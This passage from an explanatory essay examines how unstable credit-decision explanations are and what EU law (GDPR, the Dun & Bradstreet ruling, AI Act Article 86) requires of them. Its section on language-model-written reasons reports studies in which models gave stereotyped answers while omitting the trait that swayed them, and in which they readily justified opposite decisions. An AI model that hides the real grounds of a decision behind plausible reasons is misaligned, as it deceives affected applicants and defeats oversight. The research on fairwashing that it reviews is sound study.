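3. A ranking that survives retraining has to be the same for both.
4. The ranking can therefore have the first two properties only if it leaves income and the ratio unranked.

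The argument assumes only that two such models exist, and Caraker and colleagues verified it with the proof checker Lean. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found that retraining the model changed the rankings in 68% of them. In their credit example, SHAP can rank income first in about half of 20 retrained models and the debt ratio first in the other half. Such an even split requires two nearly interchangeable inputs. The rankings also describe importance across a whole dataset, so the main reason for refusing one person may change more or less often than the rankings do.

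Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models and reporting a tie when two inputs are too close to separate. This makes the ranking of inputs stable, but the average describes all the models, while the lender used only one to refuse the applicant. The refusal letter could therefore cite the applicant's debt ratio even if that model ignored it. The lender could solve this by basing its decisions on the average score of all the models, because the SHAP values of an average score are the averages of the individual models' SHAP values.

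How much the model matters in practice seems to depend on the data. When Sudjianto and Burakov replaced their original model with models from two other software libraries, the main reason changed for only 3% to 6% of refused applicants, compared with 32% when the reference data changed. Their training set was large, though, and they had grouped closely related inputs, such as a credit card's balance and limit, so a shift between them would not count as a change. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than redrawing the reference data when datasets were small, as with German Credit, and less when they were large.

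How stable a reason is also depends on its rank. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared several models on Taiwanese credit card data. The strongest and weakest inputs kept similar ranks from model to model, while those in the middle moved a lot. If a letter gives four reasons, the first may therefore be fairly stable across models and the fourth much less so. The study recommends extra scrutiny before lenders use the middle inputs in explanations to customers.

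### Reasons written by language models

A language model that decides on an application can also write the reasons, so nobody has to choose an attribution method or reference data, but the text may depend on details that should not matter. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models 80 pairs of scenarios about hiring, credit, medical triage and legal judgments. The scenarios in each pair differed only in a sign of the person's gender, race, age or religion, usually the name. Each scenario already included the decision, and the model only had to explain it.

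The explanations for the two people in each pair differed in length by a mean of 30 words and a median of 13.5. The number of separate reasons differed by a median of two. The differences in length were 5.9 times larger for Qwen3 32B than for LLaMA 3.3 70B.

These results are weaker evidence of discrimination than they may seem. Veldanda tested whether the absolute differences were greater than zero. Because absolute differences can't be negative, almost any variation in wording would pass this test. A better baseline would be swapping two names that suggest the same gender and ethnicity. If that changed the text just as much, the cause would be general sensitivity to wording, not the person's group. Either way, two applicants with the same record could receive different reasons for the same decision.

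Veldanda also asked each model to justify the opposite decision in the identical scenario, and obtained a text in 396 of 400 cases. The other four failed for technical reasons. So the same facts about an applicant can produce both a letter explaining a rejection and a letter explaining an offer, even though the models had made neither decision. A fluent letter is therefore no evidence that the reasons it gives influenced the outcome.

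When a language model makes the decision, the reasons it gives can omit what influenced it. Veldanda describes experiments by Turpin and colleagues, who had models reason step by step about questions designed to reveal stereotypes. The models often gave stereotyped answers and justified them without mentioning the trait that had influenced them. In a hiring decision, a model might cite a lack of leadership experience when the applicant's name made the difference. The experiments used much older models, so they show that such omissions happen but not how common they are today.

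An examiner with query access can look for an omission by changing the name and requesting the decision again. If the outcome changes, the name mattered, whatever reasons the letter gives. The examiner has to compare the decisions, because comparing the letters only shows that the wording changed. Veldanda also told two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain every decision with equal care. With these instructions, the text changed 78% to 95% less when the decision was reversed, but there was no significant effect on differences in style.

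### Measuring how often the letters would change

Most of these results come from public datasets and simulations. Sudjianto and Burakov also used real credit records from the company FICO, but the records do not include the reasons that lenders gave, and the researchers had to set the pass mark themselves. A lender has what is missing: the model it used, the full applications and the letters it sent. It could measure how often its letters depend on its choices, or give a regulator the access to do so:

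1. Draw refusals at random from those of the past year. If about a third of the main reasons change, as in the simulation, some 930 refusals are enough to estimate the share to within three percentage points.
2. Repeat each explanation with the same settings to find out how often chance alone changes the reasons, and increase the computing until this almost never happens.
3. Change one choice at a time. Compare the applicants with all applicants, accepted applicants and those who narrowly passed, then switch the method, then retrain the model.
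4. Turn every result into the letter that the customer would have received, since several inputs may lead to the same sentence.
5. Count how often the main reason changes, and how often a reason disappears from the letter altogether.

Changes that follow retraining should be counted separately, because a new model may approve some of these applicants. For them, the choice of model affected the decision as well as the reason given for it. Hwang and colleagues' procedure could help separate the causes. It varies the random seed for training while keeping the explanation settings fixed, then does the reverse.

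This would take little computing. Hwang and colleagues explained 9,000 cases in about 24 hours on one graphics card, or roughly ten seconds each. At that rate, one run for 930 refusals would take about two and a half hours. If a language model writes the letters, the lender could vary the wording of the model's instructions and the applicant's name, using pairs of names from the same group as a baseline.

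The most useful figure would come from refusals that the lender later reversed because of an incorrect record. The lender could generate those letters again under each setting and count how many mention the incorrect item. If nearly all of them do, changes in the order of the reasons may do little harm. If the item appears under one choice of reference data but not another, that choice determines whether the customer has a chance to notice the mistake.

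## Whether companies can shape explanations to their advantage

A lender that measures how its letters change with the settings also learns which settings produce the letters it would rather send. Suppose a bank compares refused customers with accepted ones, and therefore gives low income as the main reason more often than anything a customer might dispute. This could have come about in three ways:

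- The bank's staff kept the software's default reference data and never tried any other.
- They tried several populations and kept the accepted customers because those letters led to fewer complaints.
- The letters are false. The model relies on the customer's ethnicity, and the bank set up the system or its explanations to hide this.

### Why a convenient choice looks like an honest one

In the first two cases, the customer gets the same letter, and its statement about income is true. The model, code and settings are also identical, so even an examiner with full access to the system would find no difference. Only the staff's reasons differ, and the evidence for those is in emails, discarded test runs and people's memories. A bank's honest choice can also become a convenient one without the bank doing anything. Its staff may choose the reference data in good faith in March, notice in June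 that this keeps a doubtful criterion out of the letters, and leave everything as it is. By contrast, someone with enough access to the model could in principle disprove a false letter.

In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) distinguish companies that give an unhelpful explanation by accident, for example because they don't know what the customer needs, from companies that knowingly pick a technically correct explanation that serves their own interests. A customer who receives only one explanation can't tell which kind of company sent it.

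Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define a counterfactual as cherry-picked if it is not the best one available by the company's own criterion, such as changing as few inputs as possible. The definition doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, so it would also cover a clerical slip. An outsider can apply it only if the company reveals its true criterion. In their example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. The table shows two of the five counterfactuals available to the lender.

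| She would have been accepted with | Inputs changed | Distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| €3,000 more income, if she were a man | 2 | 1.044 |
| €1,000 more income and a permanent job, at age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The first counterfactual is better if the lender prefers few changes, and the second is slightly better if it prefers a short overall distance. Both criteria are standard, so a lender that doesn't want to reveal that gender affects its decision can look at the results, send the second counterfactual and claim afterwards that it always ranks by distance. In Hinns and colleagues' experiments, the usual measures of quality often varied more among legitimate counterfactuals than they changed because of cherry-picking, so the cherry-picked ones did not stand out statistically.

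### Fairwashing in experiments

Fairwashing is the use of explanations to make an unfair system look fair. A company can do this by selecting true explanations or by producing false ones. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues introduced the idea in *Fairwashing* (2019), defining it as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". On real-world datasets, they found that a simple list of rules could closely match an unfair model's decisions and still be considerably less unfair. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that such explanations also worked for new cases and for other models.

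Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, survey more than 50 papers on manipulated explanations and how to defend against them. Their examples include the following findings:

- Slack and colleagues showed on credit, COMPAS and crime data that a discriminatory model could have LIME and SHAP explanations that looked harmless.
- Dimanov and colleagues found on credit, COMPAS and census data that explanations of a neural network could hide its reliance on a protected characteristic.
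- Lakkaraju and Bastani found with bail data that people trusted a model less when its explanation mentioned race or gender, and more when it mentioned factors relevant to the field.
- Schneider and colleagues collected 3,500 answers from 140 people about a model that classified film reviews, and found that manipulated explanations deceived many of them.

Counterfactual explanations can also be manipulated. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, they can appear to require equally large changes from every group even though members of a favoured group can qualify with smaller ones. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this on credit and crime data. Goethals and colleagues summarise work by Brughmans and colleagues, who found on several datasets that someone who can switch between counterfactual methods can include specific inputs in an explanation or leave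 them out.

These experiments show that explanations can be manipulated, but not whether companies do this. The researchers controlled the models, the data and the explanations, and most of the attacks in Baniecki and Biecek's survey assume a neural network. Some defences in the survey at least partly exposed manipulated explanations on the same credit and COMPAS data. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) also caution, in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that Anders and colleagues give specific examples in which an explanation method can't distinguish a fair model from an unfair one, but don't prove that this always happens.

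Accurate information can also mislead people. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people a model that predicted Black men would fail the US bar exam and everyone else would pass. Some participants saw little more than the predictions, while others also saw correct details that were irrelevant to whether the model was fair. Those who saw the most details agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, and the rest 69.5%. Among the 28 who saw the fewest, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other two groups. The extra details also raised the average rating for racial fairness from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 7, but ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. A bank could add such details to its letters in good faith and still discourage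 people from objecting.

### Motives, control and risk

Goethals and colleagues think companies would manipulate explanations mainly to avoid liability, promote their beliefs or make money. A bank that favours one group may want to hide it, and a carmaker may want to attribute an accident to human error. A recruiter who prefers younger staff could give older applicants explanations they can't act on. Another recruiter could tell an applicant that knowing Python would have secured an interview, because a course provider pays to advertise next to that explanation. Some motives are benign, such as avoiding explanations that reinforce a stereotype, but Goethals and colleagues question whether companies should have the power to decide that.

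When a company refuses someone a loan or a job, avoiding liability is probably the strongest of these motives. The company can pick a convenient explanation as long as it runs the explanation software. To build a system that misleads, it usually also needs control over the model or its data, which a bank that buys its credit scores from another company may not have. The seller has that control but is less exposed to complaints from refused customers. Its incentive is more indirect, because banks may prefer a product whose explanations cause them no trouble.

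Building a system to mislead is also riskier, because it leaves traces in code and data and several employees may have to keep quiet about it. If a company instead picks a convenient way to generate explanations, it leaves almost no trace and can defend the choice as a reasonable technical decision. A company that merely wants to avoid complaints therefore has little reason to build a misleading system.

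### Wrong explanations in practice

A case against the American student lender Earnest Operations shows how hard it is to tell concealment from carelessness. In the settlement, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General alleges that Earnest sent refused applicants incorrect reasons. Employees who refused applications manually had to choose the reasons from a drop-down menu, and if the real reason was missing, they picked another. Later, a program generated the reasons. When it failed to produce a specific one, an employee had to work out why the model had refused the applicant without being able to see how the model had decided.

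Some versions of the menu lacked educational criteria that counted in the score, such as the average default rate at the applicant's university. The Attorney General also alleges that this criterion put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Omitting it from the menu could therefore keep one of the most contestable reasons out of the letters. The company could have omitted it deliberately, but poor maintenance of the menu would explain the omission just as well.

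The Attorney General did not have to choose between these accounts, because she alleged only that Earnest "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Earnest denies all the allegations. The $2.5 million it agreed to pay also settled the allegations of discrimination, so the sum doesn't show how much giving wrong reasons alone would cost a company. The settlement was announced on 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025).

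Researchers have also found wrong explanations on social media. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues collected 26,173 advertisements and their explanations from 35 Facebook users, and ran their own advertising campaigns targeting the same users. Facebook's explanations named at most one of the characteristics the researchers had selected for targeting, and sometimes suggested ones they had never selected. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (2024), Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou tested TikTok with automated accounts. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account, although that account had never posted a comment.

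Neither study establishes that the platform meant to mislead anyone. The researchers could check the platform's explanations because they had chosen the audience for the advertisements and controlled what the accounts did. Someone who receives a refusal letter from a bank doesn't have comparable information to check the bank's explanation against.

### Whether deliberate cases are rare or undetected

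Researchers have repeatedly shown that explanations can be manipulated, but published research contains little evidence of companies doing so deliberately. Goethals and colleagues use imagined companies to illustrate the motives, and Hinns and colleagues describe their loan example as fictional. The lack of evidence may be because companies rarely manipulate explanations or because outsiders rarely find out.

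The lack of known cases is stronger evidence that companies are not misleading customers when deception is more likely to be exposed. Suppose 100 companies deliberately mislead their customers. If each has a 1% chance of exposure, there is a 37% chance that none is exposed (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If each has a 10% chance, the chance that none is exposed falls to less than one in 30,000.

The chance that a convenient choice will be exposed is probably closer to the lower figure, or below it. The letters are true, each customer sees only one of them, and a regulator would need internal messages to prove why the company chose its settings. Even in the Earnest case, the Attorney General was investigating underwriting and targeted advertising, and the settlement relies on details of the company's internal systems that no applicant could have seen. The scarcity of known cases is therefore almost no evidence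 of how often companies choose explanations for convenience.

The lack of known cases is some evidence that few companies build systems to mislead, because several people would know about such a system and an investigator or a former employee could point to the code. Companies also have easier options, such as sending a vague letter. But the evidence is weak, because few outsiders examine a lender's explanations. According to Baniecki and Biecek, Merrer and Trédan found in experiments with credit data that users would need an impractical number of queries to detect a remote service that hid its real reasons.

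Convenient choices are therefore probably the more common problem. Intent is also hardest to prove in these cases, so it matters a great deal whether the law requires proof of it.

### Whether a misleading explanation is unlawful

Under the GDPR, companies must process personal data fairly and transparently, and must be able to demonstrate that they do. A bank that gives a false reason violates the transparency principle, and authorities can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They don't have to prove that the bank meant to deceive, because the Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that a fine requires either intent or negligence. A menu of reasons that omits the real ones could therefore expose a European lender to a fine even if nobody designed it to hide them.

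A valid explanation that a company has selected to its advantage is harder to classify, because whether it violates the GDPR depends on how complete an explanation must be. That question was part of the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The accountability principle helps the customer somewhat, because the bank has to justify its practice. This is easier for a bank with a dated record of why it compares people with accepted customers than for one that has to think of a reason after a complaint.

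The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits selected explanations more closely. Under the directive, a company can mislead consumers with correct information if the overall presentation is likely to deceive them, or by omitting important information they need. Again, the company need not intend to mislead. In a 2015 case about the Hungarian cable company UPC, the Court of Justice held that giving wrong information to a single customer could be a misleading practice, even if it was an honest mistake. Goethals and colleagues describe the selection of explanations as completely unregulated, which is an overstatement where this directive applies.

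However, the directive protects only consumers, so a rejected job applicant can't normally rely on it. The practice must also be likely to affect a decision about a purchase or contract. A customer who takes out a more expensive loan because of a one-sided explanation has a plausible claim, but one who drops a discrimination complaint may not, because that isn't a decision about buying anything. The Earnest case doesn't settle whether a company may choose which accurate reasons to give American consumers, since the Attorney General objected only to reasons that were inaccurate or not specific.

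Under the AI Act, a company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request also risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. For large companies, the higher figure applies. If the authority asks only for the explanation that the customer received, a bank can hand over a convenient letter without saying anything false. But the authority could also ask which other explanations the bank computed, what criterion it used to choose among them and when it adopted that criterion. A bank that then leaves out the discarded results, or claims it had the criterion from the start when it adopted it afterwards, gives an incomplete or false answer, and its internal records could prove it.

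## What EU law requires an explanation to get right

A lender that sends a true but convenient explanation violates the GDPR only if the regulation entitles the customer to more. The text leaves this largely open. Article 22 allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences of the processing. Only recital 71, in the non-binding preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision, listing it among the safeguards people should have.

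### The dispute over whether a right exists

Before the GDPR took effect in 2018, researchers already disagreed about whether these passages together create a right to explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the passages effectively would. Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that they would not. Legislators had considered putting a duty to explain decisions in the binding text but left it out. The phrase about the logic involved also appears in Articles 13 and 14, in the rules on the notices companies send when they collect data. Nobody has made a decision at that point, so the phrase can only refer to how the system works in general.

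Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles objected the same year that information is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their rights. A person can also make a request under Article 15 after the decision, when the company has a specific result to explain. The dispute matters for unstable explanations because a company can describe a model in general terms without using an attribution method. If the law required only such a description, a bank could comply without working out why it refused a particular customer.

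In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In the case, a bank had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that its business customers made the decisions. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank usually could not explain it because it does not know how the agency calculated it.

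Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) call this a marked tightening of Article 22 in their legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*. Previously, many lawyers thought the article did not apply if a human reviewed each case, even if that human tended to trust the computer.

Under the SCHUFA ruling, a refused customer may also have to ask two companies for a full explanation. The credit agency can explain the score but may not know the minimum score the bank requires. The bank sets that minimum but does not know what lowered the customer's score.

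### The refused phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B appealed, citing a trade secret, and lost in the Federal Administrative Court in October 2019. D&B had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the court found that this did not enable her to understand how the score had come about.

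That decision became final, but D&B sent nothing more, and the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, considered the duty fulfilled. CK then turned to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B owed her. The expert listed the following as a minimum:

- the data about CK that D&B had processed, such as her date of birth and address;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
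- the value that D&B had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Vienna court had a particular reason to want a check, because the information D&B had given CK, including the score, suggested that her credit was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal was that she could not pay €10 a month. The judgment does not give the weights D&B used, but invented figures show how the same data can produce two such results. Suppose an agency gives a customer 90 points out of 100 for her age, 80 for the years at her address and 10 for her neighbourhood, and the pass mark is 50. With equal weights, her score is (90 + 80 + 10) / 3 = 60, and she passes. If the agency really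 weights the three facts at 20%, 10% and 70%, her score is 18 + 8 + 7 = 33, and she fails. A letter that gave the first score and mentioned equal weights would be wrong, even though it was clear and concise.

The Vienna court feared that the right would be useless if a company could give incorrect information and the recipient had no way to find out. It therefore asked the CJEU whether information counts as meaningful only if the person can determine whether the decision was really based on it.

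### What the Court required

The CJEU began with the wording, which differs between languages. The information must be useful in the Dutch and Portuguese versions, relevant in the Romanian, and important in the Spanish and Polish, while the English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It also pointed to the Czech and Polish versions, which use "procedure" and "principles" where the English version uses "logic".

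The Court then reasoned that people receive this information mainly so that they can express their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Citing recital 71, it concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for them, largely as Selbst and Powles had argued.

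A company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach a specific result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must meet these requirements even if its system is complicated.

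The Court rejected only "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula". Metikoš reads the judgment more broadly, as excluding the formula altogether. Under the Court's wording, a bank could still send a three-line scorecard with a sentence about each line, or add the formula to a plain explanation so that an adviser can check it.

For profiling like D&B's, the Court added that the Vienna court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. This resembles Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual proposal, but the company must still describe what the system actually did. The Court also referred to variation in the data that the system took into account, which hardly fits a single counterfactual picked by the company.

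The Court came closest to requiring accuracy in dealing with CK's two contradictory results. If D&B had merely withheld the real assessment, CK could obtain it through her ordinary right of access to her data. But D&B also had to explain why the real result differed from the one it had told her, and what procedure and principles it had used to reach the real one. A description of the equal-weights calculation was not enough, however clear.

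The Vienna court had asked about verifying the explanation, but the Court did not answer this directly. It replied that people can verify their personal data under another part of Article 15. It also summarised the questions as being about an "exhaustive explanation", then left the word "exhaustive" out of its answer. People are therefore entitled to a true explanation, but the judgment gives them no general way to test it themselves.

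The table applies the judgment to the invented customer with 33 points.

| What the agency tells her | Likely result under the judgment |
|---|---|
| "We gave your age, address and neighbourhood equal weight" | Not enough, because this calculation did not lead to the refusal |
| The program code of the scoring system | Not enough, because she cannot understand it |
| "We used your age, your years at the address and your neighbourhood" | Required, but does not explain the refusal |
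| "Your neighbourhood made up 70% of the score and received 10 points out of 100" | Probably enough together with the list of data |
| "With 35 points for your neighbourhood, you would have passed" | Possibly enough together with the list of data |

### When two valid methods name different reasons

The judgment bars a company from describing the wrong calculation. It is less clear what the company must do when SHAP and a counterfactual method, both applied to the right model, give different reasons.

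Sometimes the company can avoid the problem by stating the rule its model applied. A lender whose model refuses anyone with both a short credit history and high debt can say so. That rule does not rank the two conditions, so a letter that calls debt "the main reason" would add a ranking the system never applied. But a model made of several hundred decision trees has no rule short enough to fit into a letter, so the lender has to summarise it, and the summary can depend on the method used.

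There is a good case that even a summary has to be faithful. A person can contest the real grounds of a decision only if the explanation describes them, and the Court linked the right to an explanation to the ability to contest the decision. On this reading, a lender could not rely on LIME without further checks, because a letter based on LIME's stand-in model may describe a procedure that nobody applied. A lender that used exact SHAP values would have to state the comparison they are based on.

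On the other reading, a general description is enough. Principles are general by nature, and the Court cited 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, under which a company should find simple ways to communicate the rationale or criteria behind a decision. Elsewhere, the same guidelines call for the factors and their weight at an aggregate level. The Court also repeated that the right of access forms a whole with the duties in Articles 13 and 14 to inform people in advance, which favours giving the phrase they share one meaning. A bank could then write that it considers income, debts and past payments, and that past payments usually count most. It would never have to compute the reasons for one customer's refusal, so the disagreement between LIME and SHAP about those reasons would not matter legally.

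This second reading is hard to reconcile with the outcome for CK. D&B had already given her a general description, and the Court still required it to explain how it had reached her actual result. However, the judgment leaves considerable room for simplification. A company may group twenty similar inputs under "payment history" or leave out details that made no difference, as long as the explanation still describes the system that made the decision and doesn't substitute a different calculation.

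The two readings therefore disagree mainly about how much detail people should get. Under both, a bank breaks the law if it attributes a refusal to low income when its model ignores income. Neither settles which of several true explanations a company should send. The judgment's only guidance on that choice is the purpose of the right. A court could find a truthful letter insufficient if it mentions only income and so gives the applicant no chance to contest a more doubtful criterion.

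A cautious company could list all the data that influenced the result and show how several changes to the data would have affected it. It could check both against the model, and it would not have to rank the inputs, so most of the disagreement between attribution methods would not matter. But a complete list of 200 inputs is no longer concise, so the company would again have to make choices, even if only about how to group the inputs.

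German authorities have also insisted on individual reasons. In 2023, Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000. The bank had automatically refused a credit card to a customer with a good credit score and a high regular income, and when he asked why, it described its scoring only in general terms. The commissioner expected it to name the data, the decisive factors and the criteria for the refusal in his case. In 2025, Hamburg's commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately explaining automated refusals to customers with good credit. Both companies had told their customers too little. A specific but wrong explanation would be a harder case, because the authority would first have to discover the error.

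### The right to explanation in the AI Act

Many decisions fall outside the GDPR right because a human plays a real part in them. Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these. It entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, the European Parliament added it late in the legislative process, and neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position contained anything like it.

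The deployer owes this explanation, not the company that developed the system. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, notes that an insurer that buys software to calculate premiums must give its own customers the explanation. If a phone operator obtains a score from a credit agency, the agency is probably the deployer, according to the manual, because the score prepares the main decision. This reading matches the SCHUFA ruling. Customers who do not know which agency supplied the score can find out by requesting access to their data under the GDPR.

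The right applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for credit scoring, recruitment, university admissions, public benefits, and life and health insurance, but not for detecting financial fraud. The deployer must have made the decision on the basis of the system's output. Recital 171 narrows this to decisions that rest mainly on the output, while Wendehorst and Dorffner would include any use that can substantially influence the result. Under the prevailing view, the decision must also be unfavourable. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center says that an approved loan, for example, would not trigger the right, but it recommends a broad interpretation in doubtful cases. A loan approved at an unusually high interest rate could be such a case.

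A listed system does not count as high-risk if it has no material influence on decisions, for example because it only improves the wording of a document. Companies could abuse this exemption to avoid giving explanations. Wendehorst and Dorffner therefore suggest that deployers should be able to rely on it only if the system already qualified when the provider, the company that develops or sells it, put it on the market. A deployer of a high-risk system could then not avoid giving an explanation by claiming to have used the system only in a minor way. Listed systems that profile people are always high-risk, so the exemption does not apply to most credit scoring.

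The table compares the two rights in four typical cases.

| Case | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's software refuses a loan without human involvement | The bank must explain | Adds only what the GDPR does not provide |
| A phone operator draws strongly on an agency's score | The agency must explain | Probably also the agency, with the same limit |
| A recruiter interviews an applicant but rejects them mainly because of an AI assessment | Probably does not apply | The employer must explain |
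| A clerk uses AI to polish the wording of a refusal | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The limit in the first two rows comes from Article 86, which applies only where EU law does not otherwise provide the same right. Since the SCHUFA ruling, the GDPR covers much of what Article 86 was meant to add. Wendehorst and Dorffner acknowledge this, but argue that the legislators cannot have intended a rule with no effect, so Article 86 must reach further than Article 22 of the GDPR. How much it adds for a fully automated refusal is uncertain. A bank might have to describe the AI system's role separately, but the explanation the GDPR requires would usually include that already.

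### The main elements of a decision

*Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), another report for the Austrian ministry, notes that the AI Act does not specify what a company has to include in an explanation. The CJEU was first asked to interpret Article 86 in November 2024, in *Yettel Bulgaria*, well before the article could apply.

Suppose an AI system gives a job applicant 62 points out of 100, mainly because she has never managed a team, and the recruiter rejects her after an interview. The employer has to tell her that the system assessed her and that the recruiter largely followed the assessment. It is less clear whether the employer must also explain the score. Article 86 of the AI Act refers to the elements of the decision, whereas the GDPR refers to the logic of the processing, so an employer could argue that the score is an element of the decision but that Article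 86 doesn't require an explanation of how the system reached it.

This fits poorly with the purpose of the right. According to recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and nobody can contest a bare score of 62. If the applicant learns that the score reflects a lack of management experience, she can point out that she ran a department for three years. The German versions of the two laws also use the same word, "aussagekräftig", where the English versions use "meaningful". The CJEU could therefore carry over its interpretation of the GDPR, including the requirement to describe what the system actually did.

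Under the GDPR, a company can list the data it used without ranking them, but Article 86 requires it to decide which elements are the "main" ones. The answer can depend on the company's settings, as in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation. The company could name every element that ranks near the top under any reasonable setting, since Article 86 uses the plural "elements" and does not require an order.

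A deployer that buys its system also depends on what the provider tells it. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. Neither requirement obliges providers to build in an explanation method, let alone a faithful or stable one. A bank that buys credit-scoring software with SHAP and preset reference data could pass on the results without knowing whom the software compared its customers with. If the instructions disclosed the comparison group, the bank could include it in its letters. But Article 13 serves deployers, and a refused applicant cannot use it to demand the instructions.

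People also need to know that a system was involved. Article 26(11) obliges deployers to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. Wendehorst and Dorffner think many people will first learn from this notice that they can ask for an explanation. They also think a deployer that stays silent should have to show, within limits, how it reached its decision if there are objective signs that it used such a system. One such sign could be that these systems are common in the industry.

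### When Article 86 starts to apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. The Austrian manual and Stanciu (2025), in the conference presentation *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, both give the earlier starting date of August 2026, which the regulation changed a few days in advance.

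Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a chart by the Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the general date of application is unchanged except for provisions with their own dates. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, likewise treats 2 August 2026 as the date for all remaining provisions that the amendment did not postpone. Neither discusses Article 86, but taken literally, both include it.

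One objection is that the right in Article 86 may not apply to any system until December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, has been postponed until then. Someone who wants an explanation now could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which plainly includes credit scoring.

Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle. It exempts operators, including deployers, from the AI Act for high-risk systems that came onto the market or into service before the postponed rules apply, unless the design later changes significantly. Every listed system in use today came into service before those rules apply on 2 December 2027. Because of this exemption, Article 86 appears to cover no system until then, even if it has formally applied since August 2026.

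A court could read the exemption more narrowly. In the recitals of Regulation 2026/1744, the legislators justify the delay by citing missing standards and authorities, and they describe the exemption mainly in terms of product design and certification. A bank can tell a customer why it refused a loan without a standard or a certificate. But Article 111(2) refers to the regulation as a whole, and the supporting duties in Articles 13 and 26(11) do not apply yet either. For now, refused applicants have a much safer claim under the GDPR.

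The exemption will also matter after December 2027. The table shows how Article 111(2) would work if courts apply it as written. According to recital 39, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model came onto the market, so later copies benefit too.

| System | When people can rely on Article 86 |
|---|---|
| Credit model in service at a bank since 2026, with no significant redesign | Not at all |
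| The same model after a significant redesign in 2028 | From the redesign |
| Unchanged copy of the 2026 model that a second bank buys in 2029 | Not until a significant redesign |
| Recruitment software that first comes onto the market in January 2028 | From the start |
| Benefits system in service at a public authority since 2026 | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

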